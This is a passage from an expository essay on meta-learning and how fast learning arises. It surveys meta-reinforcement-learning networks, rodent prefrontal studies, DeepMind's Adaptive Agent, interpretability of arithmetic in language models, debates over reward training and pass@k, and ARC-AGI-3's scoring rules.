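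Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights and tested it on photographs it had not seen in training. From the second choice onwards, it always chose the right photograph, whether or not its first guess had been correct. It followed this strategy, known as win-stay, lose-shift, more strictly than Harlow's monkeys did.

Training didn't reliably produce this result. With the best settings, 43% of runs reached top performance, and only 26% did with a simpler memory. Wang and colleagues compared the runs after 100,000 episodes, nearly 300 times as many pairs as Harlow's monkeys saw. But the monkeys could already see and reach for things, whereas the network had to learn to interpret the screen and steer its view while learning the task.

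Another experiment tested whether a network trained in this way plans with a model. A simplified version of the task has two doors and two rooms. The left door leads to room A 75% of the time and otherwise to room B, while the right door does the reverse. One of the rooms usually has a reward. Suppose you take the left door, end up in room B by chance, and find a reward. If you repeat what worked, you will take the left door again, but if you know how the doors work, you will take the right one, because it usually leads to room B.

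The network chose doors as if it had a model of how they worked, although the algorithm that trained it doesn't build or use one. Stored responses to recent events, such as "after left, room B and a reward, go right", could produce the same choices, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their network used these rather than planning. So choices that seem to come from reasoning about an environment's structure may come from a well-trained habit.

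### A proposal about the prefrontal cortex

Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) proposed that the brain has the same two loops. The chemical dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. On the standard view, this signal gradually changes connections in the brain, making the animal more likely to repeat successful actions, much as Thorndike described. Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that these slow changes also train a network centred on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until the network's activity amounts to a second, faster learning process.

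Their evidence came from simulations. In one, a network played a bandit task whose payout rates were stable at some times and changed quickly at others. People in an earlier experiment had learned faster in the changeable periods, when old results soon became useless. The network also learned faster in those periods, even though its weights were frozen. Its effective learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used in its outer loop, so the slow process had produced a fast one that worked quite differently.

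A simulation can show only that the brain could work like this, but experiments on animals have since supported part of the proposal. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained mice to choose between two water spouts. One spout was more likely to have water, and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over many sessions, the mice got better at following these changes.

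The researchers then used light to block the strengthening of connections in one prefrontal region, the orbitofrontal cortex, after every choice in 30 training sessions. The five treated mice improved more slowly from session to session than five untreated mice. In mice that were already experts, switching the region off altogether impaired learning from trial to trial, but blocking the strengthening of its connections didn't. The region therefore seems to support fast learning through its activity and slow learning through changes in its connections, as the proposal predicts.

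Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, studied how prefrontal activity changed as four rats learned to collect rewards from three patches with two ports each. While a rat stayed in a patch, the ports there became less likely to give a reward, and they recovered after the rat left. At first the rats typically stayed in a patch until the rewards ran out. Over roughly 9,500 trials each, they learned to leave more often straight after a reward, visit a poorer patch briefly and return to the best one. In the late sessions, prefrontal activity reset while a rat was still travelling to a new patch, before it could know whether the ports there would give a reward. In the early sessions this reset was weak or absent.

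The proposal has therefore held up well in rodents, at least in its claim that slow learning shapes a separate fast process. The role of dopamine is less certain, because Hattori and colleagues interfered with connections in the cortex, not with the dopamine signal. Sun and colleagues' recordings show that brain activity and strategy changed together, but not that one caused the other. The mice also apparently didn't learn to exploit one feature of the task, though comparable networks did. Water stayed at a spout until a mouse collected it, so the longer a mouse ignored a spout, the more likely it was to hold water.

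### Adaptive Agent

The tasks so far are much simpler than those people face in a new game. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the same method on a far larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their program, Adaptive Agent (AdA), moves around a three-dimensional world with a first-person view and picks up objects.

Each task combines a landscape, a goal and a set of rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come near each other. The program that generates tasks can hide all or part of a rule, and it adds rules that lead to dead ends. Over 10^40 tasks are possible. The team drew 25 billion for training and automatically selected those that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA.

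Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world returns to its starting state. AdA keeps its memory across trials until the task changes. In training, it had one to six trials at each task. The version that the team compared with people had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. The world runs at 30 frames per second, so that is over a century of continuous play even at one frame per step.

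In one of the test tasks, the goal is to hold a black cube, but there isn't one in the world. One hidden rule makes a black cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that AdA needs. In its first trials, AdA tries out combinations until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. In later trials, it repeats the successful combination and gets faster at collecting the objects. By the eighth trial, it does nearly as well as a version trained further on the test tasks.

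The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of them, and the second trial was especially helpful. The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and people who had practised the controls. Both improved over the trials, AdA at least as steeply as the people. Thirteen trials take less than nine minutes, so AdA learned these tasks about as quickly as people. The scores themselves are harder to compare, because the people reported lag and some tasks needed precise control that suited AdA better.

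AdA relies on trial and error in both loops. It needs the early trials to discover the hidden rules, and its inner loop is fast because it experiments well. It can also start with some information, since its inputs include the goal and any rules the task doesn't hide. But the results don't show how much of its behavior AdA works out from the visible rules and how much it learned from similar tasks.

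### Human rules of thumb from limited networks

When the outer loop has to keep the learner simple as well as maximise reward, it can produce heuristics that psychologists had already described in people. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, tried this first with a two-armed bandit. They trained recurrent networks under an objective closely related to the principle of minimum description length, which favours strategies that take little information to write down. The differences between their models resembled differences between individual people.

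*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) then applied the idea to choices between two options. Suppose you are choosing between two films. Film A has the higher average rating, while film B has a director you know and has won an Oscar. You could weigh every attribute by its importance, but psychologists have suggested two simpler rules. In *one-reason decision-making*, you use only the most important attribute that differs between the options, so if ratings are your best guide, you watch film A. In *equal weighting*, you count the attributes in favour of each option, so you watch film B, which wins two to one.

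Binz and colleagues' model learned to make such choices across many problems while using limited computational resources. They didn't build either rule into it. The strategy it learned depended on what it knew about the attributes beforehand:

| Known beforehand | Strategy that the model learned |
|---|---|
| The order of the attributes by importance | One-reason decision-making |
| That each attribute counts in an option's favour | Equal weighting |
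| Neither | A separate weight for each attribute |

Simple rules can lead to choices as good as those from more complex rules. A learner with only a few examples can easily misjudge the weights of many attributes, and a rule with fewer weights to estimate avoids this. In one comparison that Binz and colleagues cite, a one-reason rule did as well on average as a standard statistical method across 20 real-world problems.

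In three experiments testing the model's predictions, the vast majority of people reportedly used a heuristic whenever it was the best strategy for someone with limited resources. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people use such heuristics, since their use should depend on what people know about the attributes.

But the result doesn't show that people acquired the rules the way the model did. If you know that ratings are the best guide, you could decide to go by ratings after a moment's thought, as a heuristics generator would, without learning from thousands of earlier choices. The experiments show that people choose a rule that suits their information, which both accounts predict.

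### Two timescales of one process

These networks suggest that the two accounts of general intelligence describe one process at different timescales. Slow trial and error across many tasks gives a learner priors and ways of exploring that let it do well on a new task after very few attempts. Someone who watched only the new task would see something like a heuristics generator, even though the learner acquired this ability through trial and error.

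| Learner | Earlier training | Experience needed in a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow's monkeys | Up to 344 pairs of objects | One choice, for over 90% accuracy |
| Network on Harlow's task | About 100,000 episodes | One choice |
| Adaptive Agent | Over a century of play | A few trials of 10 to 40 seconds |

Learning can happen on more than two timescales. People wrote the outer-loop learning rule for all the networks above, but in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Oh and colleagues used meta-learning to discover a reinforcement learning rule. Humans could similarly have three nested levels, with evolution as the outermost, then learning over a lifetime, then learning within a single task.

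Reward, memory and a varied set of tasks can be enough to produce fast learning with sensible exploration. This removes one reason to think that people need a special faculty for new situations.

However, the timescale argument doesn't show that the two accounts agree about how fast learning works. Most of these networks learn a new task from the results of their own actions. The bandit network performed at chance without its reward input, whereas Ruthenis's heuristics generator shouldn't need any results. The planner FF also shows that good heuristics can come from sources other than long practice, because human designers created its procedure for deriving them. The argument therefore explains where a fast learner could come from, but not whether such a learner reasons about the new task or recognises it as a variation on old ones.

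### Outside the family of training tasks

If the network only recognises variations, it should fail on tasks outside the family it trained on. This is the main objection to the timescale argument. A general intelligence should cope with tasks unlike any it has seen, but the objective J(θ) rewards good performance only on tasks from D.

Wang and colleagues found some of this failure even in bandits, where networks trained on paired arms did worse on unrelated arms than a network trained on unrelated arms. The table of five pulls shows how this could happen. Suppose the left arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the right arm 90%. A learner trained on paired arms expects one good arm and one bad one. That expectation helped it learn quickly in training, but here it gets several rewards from the left arm, wrongly concludes that the right arm must be bad, and may never try it.

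The mix of training tasks can cause a similar problem within a single family. *Connect the Dots (2026)*, a study of how to train agents to use context, analyses a minimal problem with two actions and two contexts. The network's preference for the first action is the sum of a term that depends on the context and a bias that is the same in both contexts. If the first action is right in 90% of training episodes, the network can get 90% of the available reward through the bias alone. If the proportions reversed after training, a network that relied only on this bias would get 10%. *Connect the Dots* proves that a standard training method produces a network that responds to the context if the mix is sufficiently balanced, but an unbalanced mix leads to a fixed preference that generalises poorly.

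AdA has limits of the same kind. People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in its training world. Watching a person solve a task first sometimes helped AdA a great deal, but it couldn't make up for what the training tasks lacked. AdA also stopped improving after about 13 trials if it had never had more than six in training. When the Adaptive Agents Team trained it with up to 24 trials per task and gave it a longer memory, it kept improving over episodes of more than half an hour. So the outer loop determined both what the inner loop could learn and how long it could keep learning.

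However, the networks can still work somewhat outside the family of tasks they trained on. AdA improved up to the thirteenth trial after training with at most six, and it made some use of demonstrations despite never seeing any in training. Wang and colleagues' networks also handled paired arms whose payout rates differed from those in training. Networks trained on easy pairs, where one arm paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, did at least as well on hard pairs of 60% and 40% as networks trained on the hard ones. The networks transferred well when only the numbers changed, but did badly when the structure of the tasks changed, as the first section's table predicts for trial-and-error learners.

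A defender of the timescale argument can answer that these families of tasks were too narrow. As a family grows, a general method may become a better solution than separate habits, as Wentworth argued for search. Some evidence supports this. AdA did better on new tasks when it trained on 25 billion tasks than on 200 million, and the difference was greater for a larger network. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate a standard planning algorithm. A network that can plan a route through any maze has learned more than a list of mazes, although mazes are still a single family of tasks.

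The objection also applies to people. They solved Spacer Tool, but people often use one object to move another, so the task was new to AdA in a way that it wasn't to them. Their success shows that they had broader experience than AdA, but not that they could have solved the task without that experience.

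## Language models: stored methods, learning from the prompt and training by reward

A language model has much broader experience than Adaptive Agent, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next *token* (a word, part of a word or a number) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make the correct token more likely. This is learning by correction in Barto's sense, since the text supplies the right answer. This stage produces a *base model*. Many developers then have the model attempt problems and reward it for correct answers, which is trial-and-error learning.

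Researchers can therefore look for heuristics that a model already holds, check what it does with new information in its prompt, and measure what practice adds.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A model could have memorised the answer or learned a general procedure, such as subtracting column by column. Most of their analysis concerns Llama3-8B, which has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it has to produce "158" all at once rather than one digit at a time.

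To find the parts of the network that matter, they ran the model on this prompt but replaced one part's activity with its activity on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If 158 then became much less likely, that part mattered. In the second half of the network, about 200 *neurons* per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough for correct arithmetic. Neurons are units that respond to some pattern in the input and raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens.

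One of these neurons responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range, a heuristic that narrows down the answer. Other neurons respond to remainders, to patterns of digits or to the size of one of the two numbers. Suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of the 31 numbers in the range, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and only 158 also has the right remainder. Each neuron adds a little to the scores rather than eliminating candidates in turn, and 158 gets the highest total because all three neurons raise its score.

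Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of heuristic they had defined beforehand. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other sums. Several heuristics contribute to each answer, so accuracy didn't drop to zero. When they instead switched off, for each sum, 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to it, the model got almost every sum wrong.

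The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. The sums it got wrong involved slightly more relevant neurons than the sums it got right, but those neurons contributed less to the correct answer. A correct column-by-column procedure wouldn't fail this way.

Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed slowly over this period, and the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. The model therefore built up its rules from many examples, as Lenat's phrase "compiled hindsight" suggests, although most of the hindsight came from the people who wrote the training text.

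In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether such heuristics depend on the form of the question by giving three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. A small core of neurons contributed in all three formats, and these neurons consistently belonged to the same families of heuristics. Neurons outside this core tended to be specific to one format.

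Models sometimes solve a calculation in one format and fail in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from a successful run into a failed run with the same numbers. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model has the right neurons but activates them wrongly in the failed run. The copied activity may already contain the answer, though, so the result is clearer evidence that these neurons determine the answer than of why the failed run went wrong.

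### One procedure seen in pieces

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a similar calculation in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced most of the network with a more readable approximation made of *features*, units that often stand for a recognisable concept. They then followed which features activated which others, and checked the results by changing the same features in the real model.

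To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for "ends in 5". The model answers 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Textbooks describe this method, but the trace shows no sign that the model used it. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence of whether it derived a method or retrieved one.

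The two parallel calculations resemble two of the types in the bag of heuristics, a range and a remainder after division by 10. But together they look more like a procedure, because each has a definite job and the pair covers all two-digit sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something even more like a procedure. They report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating this helix with a "Clock" algorithm.

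A clock with ten hours shows the principle. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, the hand starts at the top and turns six tenths of the way round for the 6, then nine tenths for the 9. That makes one and a half turns, so the hand stops at 5, the last digit of the sum. This one rule handles every pair of last digits, whereas a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be one entry in a table, or one small part of a procedure that rotates points on a helix. Nikankin and colleagues argue that representations like the helix are only part of the mechanism. They also warn that people chose the types of heuristic, so a neuron's label may reflect what researchers can recognise. The evidence that the model has stored a method for arithmetic is much stronger than the evidence that it has stored many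 unrelated rules.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, although a model that produces one token at a time could have improvised most of the line and chosen a rhyme only at the end.

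These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Making the change anywhere else in the couplet had no effect on the last word.

This is planning in a modest sense, since the model picks a goal and then chooses words that lead to it. It is also close to what Wentworth means by relaxing a problem. Few words both rhyme with "grab it" and fit the subject, so the model deals with that constraint first and the grammar later. But the trace doesn't show the model composing several complete lines and comparing them, and nothing suggests that it invented the approach for this couplet. It may have learned from human verse that choosing the rhyme early makes the rest of the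 line easier to predict.

Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed the planning.

### Learning from the prompt

A model reading a prompt can learn only through changes in its activity, as the frozen bandit networks did. It can clearly learn new facts from the prompt, but whether it can learn a new method is harder to establish.

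In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that it can't. His example is a prompt that sets "vulpnftj" equal to −1 and then asks for 3 + vulpnftj. Language models answer 2, although this string has almost certainly never been a variable in their training data. Ruthenis suggests that a model has something like a form for variables, with fields for a name and a value, which it fills in before doing the sum.

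He believes that models do everything this way. The form for variables sits below one for equations, which sits below one for mathematical reasoning in general, and philosophy, physics and literary style have similar hierarchies. The model identifies the kind of problem, puts the new data in the right places and runs a method it already has. Only training can add a new form. In his terms, the models have a wealth of crystallised intelligence and no fluid intelligence.

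The traces of arithmetic partly support Ruthenis. Lindsey and colleagues found the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active in texts that contain no sums. In a list of citations, for example, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. It responds there because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The model had recognised an unusual case of addition and used its usual mechanism for adding, much as he describes.

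The model can also use the same mechanism as one step in a longer calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards the output "9", but other features respond to the form of the expression and lead the model to multiply the 9 by 3 and output "27". So the model can combine stored methods in an order set by the prompt, and many of these combinations will be new to it.

However, a system can generate a new heuristic by filling in a known form. The planner FF, for example, applies the same fixed procedure to every problem and gets a new heuristic each time. If one of a language model's stored methods works like this, the model would be a heuristics generator even though it only "slots in" new data. Ruthenis comes close to accepting this. He writes that mastering a hundred board games may carry over to the next one, and that in the limit this kind of generalisation leads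 to general intelligence. He objects that the current approach may be a ruinously inefficient way to get there.

That makes his claim hard to test, because any success can count as another known form at a higher level of abstraction. Possible examples are DeepSeek R1's penalty for missing spanners and the way language-model agents explored the unfamiliar games that they won about as quickly as people did.

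A better test would use an artificial task that needs an unfamiliar method as well as unfamiliar names, because renaming a variable changes only the data. The experimenter could invent an operation with its own rules and ask for a shortcut that works only under those rules. This would be closer to the hospital with the unusual room numbers. The experimenter would also have to vary the operation so that different versions need different shortcuts. A model that had merely matched the task to something familiar should then get some of the versions wrong.

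### Training by reward

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, without being shown how to solve them. It writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the known solution or the model's code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise.

In a common version of this method, GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and the training program compares the attempts. Attempt i gets the score

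A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores 0.75/0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one scores −0.25/0.43 = −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in only 7.7% of groups of eight, and one with a chance of one in 10,000 will do so in 0.08%. Training by reward can therefore improve only what the model already does at least occasionally, which raises the question of whether it creates anything new.

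To investigate this, researchers use a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a single attempt is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, this comes to 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%, for 256 attempts. A problem that the model nearly always gets wrong can thus still be within its reach. (In practice, researchers draw a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a success. With 3 correct out of 256, the estimate for k = 8 is 9.1%.)

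Averages over many problems can hide large changes. On a test with two problems, for example, the base model might solve the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | 1 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 36% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

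The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but it has lost the ability to solve one of the problems.

### Where base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and picture-based problems. For mathematics, they used base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and drew up to 128 or 1,024 samples per problem, depending on the test. Trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

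In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 math problems and tested it on 821 others of the same type. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Practised problems, k = 1 | Practised problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
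| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps helped almost as much on new problems as on practised ones and reduced coverage only slightly. After that, the model improved mainly on the problems it had practised and lost the ability to solve about 36 of the new ones. The later losses may therefore be due as much to repeating 2,000 problems as to reward training in general.

Yue and colleagues state that base models outperform trained ones on all their benchmarks when allowed many attempts per problem, but their comparison of six training algorithms includes exceptions. On the 821 new problems, three of the six did slightly better than the base model with 256 attempts. On another test, MATH500, all six did, though by no more than 1.2 points. Training by reward consistently more than doubled success on the first attempt but barely changed which problems the models could solve given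 many attempts.

A base model's success at large k could also be due to luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and for five of six in the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is much less likely to pass a whole set of tests.

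The trained models also seem to solve problems with methods the base models already had. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a range of programming problems, the base model could also solve 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. In a small check on two problems, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions.

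By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every k. This process, called *distillation*, is learning by correction, and it can supply steps that the smaller model would never have tried.

Yue and colleagues point out that reward training has no such limit in Go or Atari games, where programs that start from nothing discover new strategies. They attribute this to the smaller number of possible actions. A Go program can begin by playing random legal moves, but a language model that picked tokens at random would almost never write a proof. It has to rely on its prior to produce anything worth rewarding, and that prior also keeps it from trying anything very different.

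### Longer practice and longer chains of steps

Critics have two main replies. One is that most experiments stop too early. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged training can extend what a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep training stable, such as periodically resetting the reference version that limits how far the model can drift. Performance rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% in logic puzzles. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, and a higher score alone doesn't show whether a model found new methods or used old ones more reliably.

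The other reply is about what counts as new. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, start by calculating how often a model solves problems with many steps. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If practice raises the chance per step to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

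They tested this with four algebraic systems, invented or disguised to prevent the models from using remembered answers. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families practised only single operations, with 3,200 examples in each system, and then faced problems that chained two to five operations. Practising single steps enabled the models to solve some of these longer problems. Their success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, including a few of the single steps, because training raises the average reward and can improve one skill at the expense of another.

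Whether this contradicts Yue and colleagues depends on k. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts, which suggests a success rate below about 2.3%. But a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. By the 1,024-attempt standard, the base model could already solve their five-step example.

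This stops mattering for longer problems. If a problem has twenty steps and the base model has a 30% chance of getting each one right, it would need about 29 billion attempts on average to succeed once. A model with a 90% chance per step would succeed in 12% of attempts. The solution is among the base model's possible outputs, but so is every proof that anyone will ever write, so this doesn't show that the base model can solve the problem in practice.

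The studies therefore disagree partly because they tested different things:

| Study | Starting models | Tasks | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mainly base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters | Standard tests in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning | Success at least once in up to 1,024 attempts |
| *Scaling Up RL* | A distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, following instructions | Gain in performance after prolonged training |
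| Wang and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Chains of two to five operations after practice on one | No success in 128 attempts, against about one in eight |

The standard tests favour the view that practice only selects among solutions the base model had, because base models were trained on much similar mathematics and can already solve most of the problems in some attempts. The artificial chains are long enough that base models rarely solve them completely, which favours the opposite view. All of these models are small compared with the leading ones, whose developers can give them far more practice on a wider range of problems.

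### Selecting steps and building solutions

Reward training is a form of selection, because it can strengthen only what the model has already produced. But repeated selection can build something new, as natural selection does. Once training has made a three-step solution common, the model will sometimes add a fourth step, and training can then reinforce the longer solution. The pigeons that pushed a box under a banana combined their skills in a similar way, although nobody had rewarded the combination.

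This process works only if each new stage is close enough to the last for the model to reach it by chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering problems so that each prepares the model for the next can take a model beyond what its base version could do. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) accepts that prolonged training and curricula can go further than ordinary practice, but argues that models build new strategies only from skills they already have. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) supports a limit of this kind. It proves that when the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, improving much on a base model can in the worst case take an exponentially large number of rewards.

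The evidence so far suggests that practice mostly selects among single steps a model can already take, though it can combine them into whole solutions that are new to the model. Practice is unlikely to supply a necessary step that the model lacks altogether, so developers do better to add it by training the model on more text or on a stronger model's solutions. *Where RL Breaks* notes that many developers now routinely train models on hundreds of billions of tokens of text rich in reasoning before practice begins.

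## ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules must be discovered

The rules of arithmetic and competition mathematics appear many times in language models' training data. François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, designed a series of tests to remove this advantage. He based them on his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a program enough practice or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore asks how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, allowing for what it knew at the start. If two programs with similar knowledge learn to play a new game equally well, but one needs ten rounds of practice and the other needs ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

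This definition doesn't favour either account of general intelligence. A learner could be efficient because it works out good rules from little information, or because it chooses its trials well and remembers the results. But ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series, counts how many trials a learner makes.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released the test in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can use some or all of seven controls, which are five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add new mechanisms or combine old ones.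 In the game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and must change a symbol to match another object.

The designers also tried to limit the prior knowledge that could help players. They used no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go". A player therefore can't recognize a key and head for it, as people did in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. But the games assume some very general knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things on the screen may be pursuing goals.

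ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them, and the foundation keeps the other 110 hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanisms, so that practice on the public games would help little.

About ten members of the public tried each game, once each, at a testing centre in San Francisco. A game qualified if at least two of them finished it. When ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. The per-game figures in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game, r11l, finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The testers asked people to wrap up after about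 20 minutes, so some might have finished with more time.

### Counting actions and nothing else

If an AI system completes a level, its score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system took. Squaring the ratio makes inefficiency expensive. With a baseline of 20 actions, the scores are:

| Actions the system took | h / a | Score |
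|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 1% |

In official runs, the foundation saves money by stopping a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a system that needed 200 actions here would score nothing.

The baseline and the maximum have both changed. The baseline used to be the second-best person on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize found that one lucky run could set a baseline that was very hard to match, and that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still ended up below 100%. The baseline is now the median person, and the maximum is 115%. ARC Prize's documentation specifies the "upper median" of those who completed the level, so if four people completed it, the third-fastest sets the baseline. (The formula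 in the foundation's paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the documentation both give 115%.)

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game of five levels, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system that completes only the first four levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

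The baseline is tougher than it sounds because it leaves out people who failed a level. On a level that most people never finish, the median finisher is a better player than most.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can write pages of reasoning or simulate a million games without affecting its score. Like other measures of sample efficiency, the score can't distinguish careful analysis from simulated trial and error. The foundation knows that time and computation are resources too, but chose actions because it can count them the same way for people and machines. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) credits the idea to Tsividis and colleagues, who had compared people with EMPA by counting steps.

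### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

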